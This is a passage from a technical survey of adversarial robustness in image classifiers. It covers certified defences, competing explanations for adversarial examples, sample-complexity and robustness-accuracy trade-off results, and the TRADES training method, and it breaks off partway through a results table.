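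Under the ℓ2 norm, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports smoothing results of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, the highest among the methods it compares. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models outperform its own on ImageNet. These methods remove the noise before classifying the image. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used this approach to certify 71% at a radius of 0.5 in 2022, compared with 49% in 2019.

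No comparable certified result exists for ImageNet at the ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, where the best adversarially trained networks keep more than half their accuracy under attack. Perturbations within that limit can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 6.09, and the smoothed classifiers of 2019 had a certified accuracy of only 12% at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0.

Loose proofs explain only part of the gap on CIFAR-10. The Lipschitz network of 2022 labelled about 55% of clean images correctly, so even a perfect proof could not have certified 74%. In the exact verification results at 8/255, accuracy under PGD and the proven bound differed by only about one point. More of the gap comes from restricting the network so that a proof is possible. The 74% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a network of that size probably has far too many undecided units for anyone to compute the exact value.

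Some researchers now train a certifiable network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports gains at smaller limits, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10. These gains are in line with the best recent improvements but require some extra computation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses a teacher, and both teacher and student are seven-layer convolutional networks.

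### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to one image, one norm and one limit. It does not cover a sticker or a rotation that exceeds the limit. It proves only that the network's predicted label stays the same within the limit, so a network can still be certified on an image it confidently misclassifies.

A system can run the check on each image it receives, since a certified accuracy of 42% on test images does not certify any particular new image. Wong and Kolter suggest flagging every image without a certificate. If an attacker has changed the classifier's label for an image with a perturbation within the limit, the original image lies within the same distance of the altered one and has a different label, so the altered image cannot get a certificate. The check therefore catches every such attack, but it also flags many unaltered images.

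Smoothing has a small chance of error, 0.1% per image in the 2019 experiments. An attacker can also stay inside the certified radius and push the vote close to a tie, so that the classifier abstains even though the ideal smoothed classifier's label has not changed.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors in Reluplex but could not guarantee its answers. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that an attacker could exploit in a certifier for Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. A common way of estimating the Lipschitz constant L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the certified radius too large.

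The effect of rounding may be small for ordinary networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) found that the same software's robustness estimates closely matched those of a sound calculation in exact arithmetic. However, someone could still mislead a user by supplying a network built to exploit the rounding.

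## From 2018: competing accounts of why the perturbations exist

The linear explanation of 2014 shows how many tiny changes add up, but not why ordinary training produces such steep scores. The boundary tilting explanation attributed adversarial examples to overfitting, which is hard to reconcile with their transfer between networks trained on different images. From 2018, researchers proposed other causes: patterns in the data that people cannot see, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the vast range of images a network classifies as a cat, and crowding inside the network.

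### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks are vulnerable because they learn faint patterns in photographs that really do predict the label. Ordinary training rewards any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it, and a small perturbation can reverse the faint ones.

Their definitions use two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

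E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to every image:

E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can push the average in the second below zero.

Suppose each of the 3,072 values in an image is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2. Nobody could see the difference between the classes. Averaging all the values shrinks the noise to 0.0036, so whether the average is above or below mid-grey gives the right class 99.7% of the time, and this feature's correlation with the label is 0.94. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 can move every value 0.031 towards the other class, which lowers the average of y·f to −2.0. If each class differed from mid-grey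 by 0.25, the same attack would have little effect.

### Learning from wrong labels

To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else pointed to the right answer:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a target class t and use 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation, within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, that makes the network predict t.
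3. Relabel the altered image as t.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images in the ordinary way, then test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The target class was random in one version and always the next class on the list in the other, so that every cat was labelled "deer". The researchers repeated the experiment on a reduced ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog and turtle, limiting perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 3.

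| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, because everything a person can see in that training set supports a wrong answer. A network that learned from it what cats look like would call every ordinary cat a deer. The second network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and they must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class. Perturbations that only exploited quirks of the first network would not have helped the second network classify unaltered images.

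The same idea explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred adversarial examples.

### Removing the fragile patterns from the data

The converse experiment tried to leave only robust features in the training set. The researchers took an adversarially trained network and recorded its representation g(x) of each image x, meaning the outputs of its second-to-last layer. They then started from an unrelated training image and changed its pixels by gradient descent until its representation resembled g(x):

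minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over x_r

They gave the resulting image x_r the label of x. Any feature that the robust network ignores should keep its value from the unrelated starting image, and so should not predict the label. As a control, they built a second set the same way with an ordinary network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
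| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the third set, with no adversarial examples, produced a partly robust network. Vulnerability therefore cannot come from the training method alone. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the robust one, so the images were not just encoding the robust network's weights. However, at the limit of 0.5, the new network kept less than a third of the robust network's accuracy under attack. The test used up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a version of PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, because AutoAttack did not exist yet.

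### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the relabelling experiment from scratch, and nobody reported a failed replication. The researchers disagreed about how to interpret the result.

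*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that robust features can still help a network learn in the random-target version. For example, a robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack might be able to shift it by 0.1. Among images with the random label "cat", half start at 1 and half at −1, and the attack raises all of them by 0.1. Their average is then 0.1 instead of 0, and a network can learn from that. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the random-target set, and it labelled 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for the reduced ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) When the target is the next class, a dog relabelled "cat" moves only from −1 to −0.9, so a network that learns from this feature still learns the wrong association. The same classifier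 got 6.81% there, so leakage cannot explain the 43.7%.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His attack fools one network while ten others, trained separately, go on seeing the correct class:

minimise L(θ, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(θᵢ, x + δ, y)

He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target. The last two columns show how often the newly trained network labelled ordinary test images correctly and how often it labelled them as the next class.

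| Attack | Fools its own network | Fools a new network | Correct label | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fool their own network almost every time, but they don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. So a network has some adversarial examples around an image that carry useful features and some that don't, and PGD tends to find the ones that do. Ilyas's group welcomed the result because it ties transfer more closely to useful features. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues also say that networks trained on the next-class set learn the faint patterns rather than the visible ones. Nakkiran's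 first row shows the opposite, with 40.4% for the visible patterns and 23.7% for the faint ones, so the preference seems to depend on the norm and size of the perturbation.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Every image is all black (−1) or all white (1), apart from pixel noise of up to 0.1, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand any perturbation up to 0.9. A deep network was robust after one pass through 10,000 of these images, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels had forced its output to change over very short distances. This is the kind of overfitting Tanay and Griffin had in mind, and it shows that adversarial examples can arise without faint useful patterns.

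The definition also drew criticism. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) constructed a "contaminated" feature by adding a fragile but useless pattern to a robust and useful one. The sum counts as a useful, non-robust feature under the definition, although its useful part is robust. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but point out that an attack would flip only the useless part. A network trained on the relabelled images would then connect the useful part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

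Wallace (2019, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*) trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it too generalised to the ordinary test set. He regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Ilyas's group replied with the example of a model that labels a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear on green backgrounds. The wrong label still passes on a real association between green and frogs. That is a fair answer, but it makes success with wrong labels less strange than it first appears.

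The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ilyas's group say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing flaws in the network will not remove the ones that do.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the faint patterns are by testing them in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels, for instance by filling in masked parts. These non-robust features were of little use there, while robust features worked well across methods. Li and colleagues therefore call the non-robust features shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that self-supervised networks trained on the robust dataset were largely non-robust under AutoAttack, so cleaning the data does not guarantee robustness outside the setting in which Ilyas's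 group tried it.

### The same test on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Networks trained only on relabelled adversarial images scored well above chance on all five. Their class-averaged accuracy was 59.24% on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia, against 50% for guessing.

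Mouton and colleagues conclude that these networks must have relied on non-robust features alone. That conclusion is too strong, because their experiment used random targets, and Goh had shown that robust features leak into that version of the data. A run with fixed targets would have settled the question.

The team also compared the networks on test images that were blurred, compressed or otherwise corrupted, but not attacked. Adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on four of the five sets. On retinal scans they reached 60.90%, against 27.72% for ordinary networks. If this holds for real differences between hospitals, which the team did not test, the faint patterns would be a practical problem even where nobody attacks.

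### Concentric spheres

Other results explain adversarial examples without appealing to hidden patterns in the data. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied an artificial problem in 500 dimensions, where a network must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 is a perfect and robust rule. Trained networks made extremely few errors on random points, but a gradient search found errors close to typical points.

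Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction one calls north, so a small region of errors can be close to most points. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a random point is usually only about 1/√n from the equator. Suppose a classifier's errors form a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. With n = 500, the cap begins at a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, above the equator. A typical point is therefore only about 0.10 from an error, whereas two random points are about 1.41 apart. A cap is the best shape for the defender, because the isoperimetric inequality implies that errors covering the same area in any other shape would be at least as close to the other points on average.

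| Share of the sphere with errors | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

If errors become ten million times rarer, the distance grows by less than a factor of three. Other groups proved similar results for other distributions. These are called concentration-of-measure results because they rely on most of the volume lying close to any set that isn't tiny.

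Explanations based on high-dimensional geometry assume that the classifier makes some errors, which is safe, and that the data spread out over many dimensions, which is doubtful for photographs. Measurements discussed below suggest that natural images of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions. If the errors fill a cap covering 1% of a sphere in 20 dimensions, the cap begins about half a radius from the equator, and a change that large would be easy to see.

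The bounds also apply to every classifier, including people. People sometimes misjudge photographs, so if photographs were spread out like points on the sphere, an imperceptible change should turn most pictures into ones that people get wrong. The perturbations that fool networks do not seem to fool people. Ilyas and colleagues argue that because researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on standard datasets, geometric limits cannot explain why ordinary networks fail completely. The theorems still hold, but these objections suggest that photographs do not meet their conditions, or that the limit applies only to perturbations much larger than those at issue.

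### How much of image space a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues moved the question of dimension from the data to the network. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images, natural or not, that it confidently assigns to c:

{x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here D is the number of pixel values. To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the network gives class c a probability above 0.9. They then measure how the samples vary. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

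(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If only two variances are nonzero and they are equal, the ratio is 2. Variances of 1 and 0.1 give a ratio of 1.2 because the second direction contributes little. A second measure estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, but it gives only a lower bound when the dimension is large.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072. Natural images of a class scored about 10 on this measure and about 20 on the other. On ImageNet, the figures were over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results, and its dimension was no different for "a photo of a bedroom" than for a string of random letters. The samples look like noise.

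A set that fills nearly every direction should come close to every image. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a class region shaped like a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the image space. The mean squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. For D = 3,072 it is 509 when d = 20 and only 2 when d = 3,060. In their simulation the total fell from about 500 to about 50.

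They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench. More robust networks had confident regions that were lower in dimension and farther from random images. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still far above those of natural images. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest dimensions, from 80 to 140, produced samples that people could recognise as a deer, a dog or a horse.

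### Whether the dimension is a cause

The paper calls this exponential misalignment the origin of adversarial examples, but it shows a causal link only in the ellipsoid model, and even there the distance between class regions is too large. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the ℓ2 norm of the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255. The model explains why class regions get closer as they fill more directions, but not why they get close enough for such small perturbations to cross between them.

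The sampling method also ties the measured dimension to the distance. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change to the noise makes a network confident, the samples remain almost pure noise and the participation ratio stays near its maximum. The ratio falls when larger changes are needed, because they reshape the samples toward patterns the network responds to. A high dimension and a short distance may therefore both reflect how easily the network becomes confident. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from natural images follow the same trend as distances from noise, which makes the distance more relevant to real attacks but does not separate it from the dimension.

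Part of the drop in dimension may also come from robust networks' lower confidence, because the threshold is fixed at 0.9. Ordinary networks often give their chosen class a probability of 95% or more on test images, while robust ones give it 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore selects typical cats for an ordinary network but only extreme ones for a robust network.

The comparison with people is also not quite fair, because it sets every image a network would accept against existing photographs rather than every image a person would accept. A person would also call a sketch of a cat, or a cat photograph with added noise, a cat.

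None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues count this in favour of their prediction, since the correlation appeared without training for it. It also means that nobody has changed the dimension alone and measured the effect on robustness. Adversarial training could easily lower the dimension and raise robustness without one causing the other. The study also left out networks that mask their gradients, and the search failed for one class in each of two networks.

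### More features than dimensions

The superposition account concerns a network's internal features, which researchers often describe as directions in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with d outputs has room for only d directions at right angles, but it can store more than d features if their directions overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) defines superposition as the case where activating one feature partly activates others, but the features remain usable despite this interference.

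If three features in two dimensions point 120 degrees apart, activating one with strength 1 gives a reading of −0.5 on each of the others. In a larger layer the overlaps can be much smaller, but an attacker can combine them. If 200 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, activating every one of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "cat" by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. As in the linear explanation, many tiny changes add up, but here they are changes to features instead of pixels.

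Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a major cause of adversarial examples. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an indirect measure of features per dimension, and that this measure decreases with adversarial training. It also cautions that a formula for how an attack could use the overlaps between features does not establish that real attacks depend on them.

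Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the superposition proposal with the 2019 account of non-robust features. In his explanation, adversarial training makes a network lose its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. He found that the lost features had interfered more with others, on average, than those that remained. Many of the remaining features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, an arrangement that keeps interference with all other features low.

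Elimadi accepts that superposition causes adversarial examples, but the sequence of events he proposes weakens the main evidence for this. If dropping fragile features both makes a network more robust and reduces superposition, then superposition and vulnerability will be correlated even if one doesn't cause the other, so a correlation of 0.99 doesn't show that superposition is the cause.

### Gradients that people can recognise

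If adversarial examples come from patterns that people ignore, a network that does not use those patterns should resemble human vision more closely. The input gradients of robust networks provide some evidence for this. An ordinary network's gradient looks like noise when drawn as a picture, while a robust network's tends to follow the outlines of the object. Mouton and colleagues show that, for a scan of a kidney, the robust network's gradient is concentrated on relevant anatomy and barely changes under attack.

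Ilyas and colleagues derive the effect in a simple model. The two classes are Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ, and these weights are also the gradient of its score. Robust training under an ℓ2 limit leaves μ as it is but replaces Σ with

Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4)

where I is the identity matrix and λ becomes smaller as the attacker's limit grows. Take μ = (1, 0.1), with variances of 1 and 0.01. The second value differs little between the classes, but it has so little noise that it is just as informative as the first. The ordinary classifier's weights are (1, 10), at an angle of 79 degrees to the difference between the classes, and the centre of each class is only 0.20 from the boundary. With λ = 10, the robust weights are about (0.84, 0.73). The angle falls to 35 degrees and the distance rises to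 0.82, while accuracy drops from 92% to 86%. The gradient looks more like the visible difference between the classes because the classifier relies less on the faint one.

### People shown perturbed images

The objection that people are immune to adversarial examples is also uncertain, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's perception and use it in an attack. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) instead made perturbations that fooled several networks at once and tested whether they transferred to people. They showed people the altered images for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. The perturbations shifted people's choices towards the attacker's target. The same perturbations had much less effect when turned upside down, so a loss of image quality alone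 could not explain the shift.

These perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8, and people with time to look still saw the original object. The result suggests that some of the patterns networks use also affect early human vision, but it does not show that perturbations within the usual limit can fool a person.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a different kind of experiment, in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did much better than chance on most of the images. This is evidence that people can pick up some of the same cues as the computer, though guessing its label doesn't mean they saw the image that way themselves.

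### Robust networks that disagree with people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks draw the boundaries between classes where people do. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for images that two of them assigned to different classes with high confidence, such as a picture that one classified as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. Earlier studies had searched over all possible pixel values, which often produced unrecognisable images when both networks were robust. Reznik and colleagues searched only among the outputs of a generative network trained on photographs. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of the resulting images.

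The four classifiers agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy.

The figures near 50% are not as bad as they sound, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image. Each person's choice therefore matched exactly one of them, and the average over all four classifiers had to be close to 50%. The experiment could have shown one classifier agreeing with people clearly more often than the others, but it did not. People also agreed closely with one another, so ambiguous images cannot explain the result.

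Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the images give a fairer measure. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. However, this gap applies to images selected because robust networks disagree about them.

Robust training brings networks closer to people. In earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, when a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to side with the robust one. But a network can ignore every pattern that a perturbation of 4/255 could reverse and still rely on large, stable patterns that people would not use. Recognisable gradients are therefore weak evidence that a network classifies images the way people do.

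### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Better regularisation and cleaner labels should remove most transferable adversarial examples if overfitting is the main cause, but leave most of them in place if the main cause is faint useful patterns. The relabelling experiment supports the faint-pattern explanation for the examples that PGD finds, while Nakkiran's black and white squares show that overfitting can also cause adversarial examples.

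On CIFAR-10, Mądry's group found that PGD training made their wide network less accurate on clean images but far more robust. This is evidence against the idea that concentration of measure limits the robustness of ordinary networks. If it did, those networks would already be about as robust as their error rates allow, and a network with more errors could not be much more robust.

Testing the perceptual-manifold account requires a network trained to have lower-dimensional confident regions without training it on adversarial examples. If lowering the dimension raises accuracy under a strong attack, dimension is probably a cause of robustness. If it doesn't, the correlation across the 18 networks has some other source.

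Under the superposition account, a wider layer should be harder to attack because it can represent the same features with less overlap. Yet when Mądry's group widened an ordinarily trained network tenfold, its accuracy under attack barely rose. A defender of the account can reply that the wider network learned more features. A better test would train narrow and wide networks on the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, which should contain few fragile features. If the narrow networks were still much easier to fool at the same clean accuracy, overlap would be a separate cause of vulnerability.

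## From 2018: more data, larger networks and the cost in ordinary accuracy

By 2018, PGD training could produce a CIFAR-10 network that labelled every attacked training image correctly, but fewer than half of the attacked test images. The network was also about eight percentage points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary one. Researchers wanted to know whether more training images would close the gap between training and test accuracy, and whether every robust network must be less accurate on clean images.

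### How many images robust training needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many training images a robust classifier needs in a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. There are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and an image is a vector of d values:

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is the average image of class 1, g is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, while σ can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d, so a single pixel value gives little information about the class. The learner multiplies each training image by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weight vector w of a linear classifier.

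One training image is enough for high clean accuracy. Suppose d = 3,072, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 3.7. The weight vector from one image is θ plus a lot of noise. When the classifier scores a new image of class 1, the contributions of θ all have the same sign and add up to about 3,072. The noise contributions mostly cancel, leaving a typical deviation of about 800. The score has the wrong sign for roughly 0.01% of images.

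An attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁. The noise in w raises ‖w‖₁ from 3,072 to about 9,450, because the ℓ1 norm adds up absolute values and so the noise does not cancel. At ε = 0.5 the attack lowers the score by about 4,700, and the classifier mislabels about 98% of images. If the learner averages ten training images instead, ‖w‖₁ falls to about 3,870 and the same attack succeeds on only about 0.02% of images.

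Schmidt and colleagues prove that this method needs a number of images proportional to ε²√d, for limits up to ε = 1/4. They also prove that no other method can do much better, because the error of any method stays near 50% with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d images. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many images as ordinary learning, which needs only one.

The lower bound comes from what the learner still doesn't know about θ. After seeing n images, the learner can expect new images of class 1 to form a Gaussian cloud around some vector z, and those of class −1 to form the same cloud around −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from every image of class 1 and add it to every image of class −1. Both clouds are then centred on zero, and no classifier can tell them apart. While n is small, the entries of z are typically about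 √n/σ in size. They reach ε when n = ε²σ², where σ² is proportional to √d. The attack uses one perturbation per class and works against every learner, so it transfers.

The result depends on the noise being Gaussian. In a second model, every pixel value is 1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more images to be robust. But a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of any value, so a threshold at zero restores the original image exactly, and one training image is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and the network from Mądry's group had learned such thresholds by itself. When Schmidt and colleagues built thresholds into the first layer, MNIST networks needed significantly fewer training images to become robust, but the thresholds made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

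They also trained networks on random subsets of real datasets. The clearest result came from SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, where clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. The theory predicts a gap in this direction, but its factor of √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10, does not predict the size of the gap for photographs, because their pixels are not independent.

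### Weak features and clean accuracy

More data cannot help if the most accurate classifier is itself fragile. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed such a problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each input has one strong feature x₁, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each input also has d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

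With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate. With η = 3/√d, each weak feature is almost useless by itself, but their average has a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, after which the sign of the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. For d = 3,072, this takes a change of only 0.11 in each weak feature, while reversing x₁ would take a change of more than 1.

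Tsipras and colleagues prove that this affects every classifier, including those that combine both kinds of feature. If the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, the robust accuracy is at most

δ·p / (1 − p)

The reason lies in the 5% of inputs on which x₁ is wrong and only the weak features point to the right label. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can mislabel at most a fifth of these. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an input on which x₁ is right, the result looks exactly like one of those rare inputs from the other class, so the classifier gives it the other class's label at least four times in five. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the bound rises to 76%, and a classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95% for both clean and robust accuracy.

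Infinite training data would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the data distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues also found that the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depended on the size of the training set. With few MNIST images it improved clean accuracy, apparently because it acted as regularisation. With the full training sets it reduced clean accuracy, as one would expect from the model if ordinary networks use fragile features that robust networks cannot use.

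*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples. It uses a version with one weak feature, p = 0.9 and η = 3. If an input of class 1 has x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 3, the attacker can change x₂ to −3. The resulting input, (−1, −3), is over 500 million times more likely to come from class −1 than from class 1, so an ideal observer would change the label too. This is a fair criticism of the model as a description of mistakes, but it applies less well to photographs, where people decide the right label and do not see the weak features.

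### Whether the classes are too close together

If a cat photograph and a dog photograph were closer than 2ε, an attacker could turn both into the same image, and no classifier could label that image correctly for both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether images of different classes are ever this close. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they found the nearest training image of another class under the ℓ∞ norm. The smallest distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the customary limit of ε = 0.031. It was 0.737 on MNIST, and 0.094 on SVHN after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

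Yang and colleagues then prove that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. An unperturbed image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the label stays the same. Yang and colleagues point out that the Gaussian features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues overlap, which violates the separation condition. They conclude that the trade-off on real images comes from current training methods.

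The measurement rules out a conflict between the existing images, but it is weaker evidence than the ratio of seven suggests. Two photographs can be 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm because of a difference in one of their 3,072 values, so two pictures of the same dog could be as far apart as a dog and a cat. The classifier in the proof also requires access to every possible image of each class. With only the training images, it would label a new picture of a dog by its nearest neighbour, which may well be a cat. The theorem shows that robustness and accuracy are compatible in principle, but not how many images a network would need to achieve both, which is the difficulty Schmidt and colleagues had identified.

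### TRADES

A defender who has to give up some clean accuracy may want to control how much. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images that the network mislabels. The boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that an allowed perturbation can move across a decision boundary. A network with 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy therefore has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 40%.

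Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(p(x), p(x + δ)) ]

Here p(x) is the vector of probabilities the network gives for x, and D measures how far apart two such vectors are. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes k of p_k log(p_k/q_k). Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for the weight β. PGD training makes the network give the perturbed image the correct label, while the second term of TRADES only makes it give the perturbed image the same probabilities as the clean one.

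Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 on the clean image and 0.5 on the perturbed one. The clean loss is 0.36 and the divergence is 0.08. With β = 1 the clean loss dominates the objective, but with β = 6 the divergence term contributes 0.49 and training gives more weight to keeping the prediction stable. The search for the perturbation cannot start at the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there, so TRADES first adds a little random noise.

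Zhang and colleagues varied β for a CIFAR-10 network with 18 layers, testing it with 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.031.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
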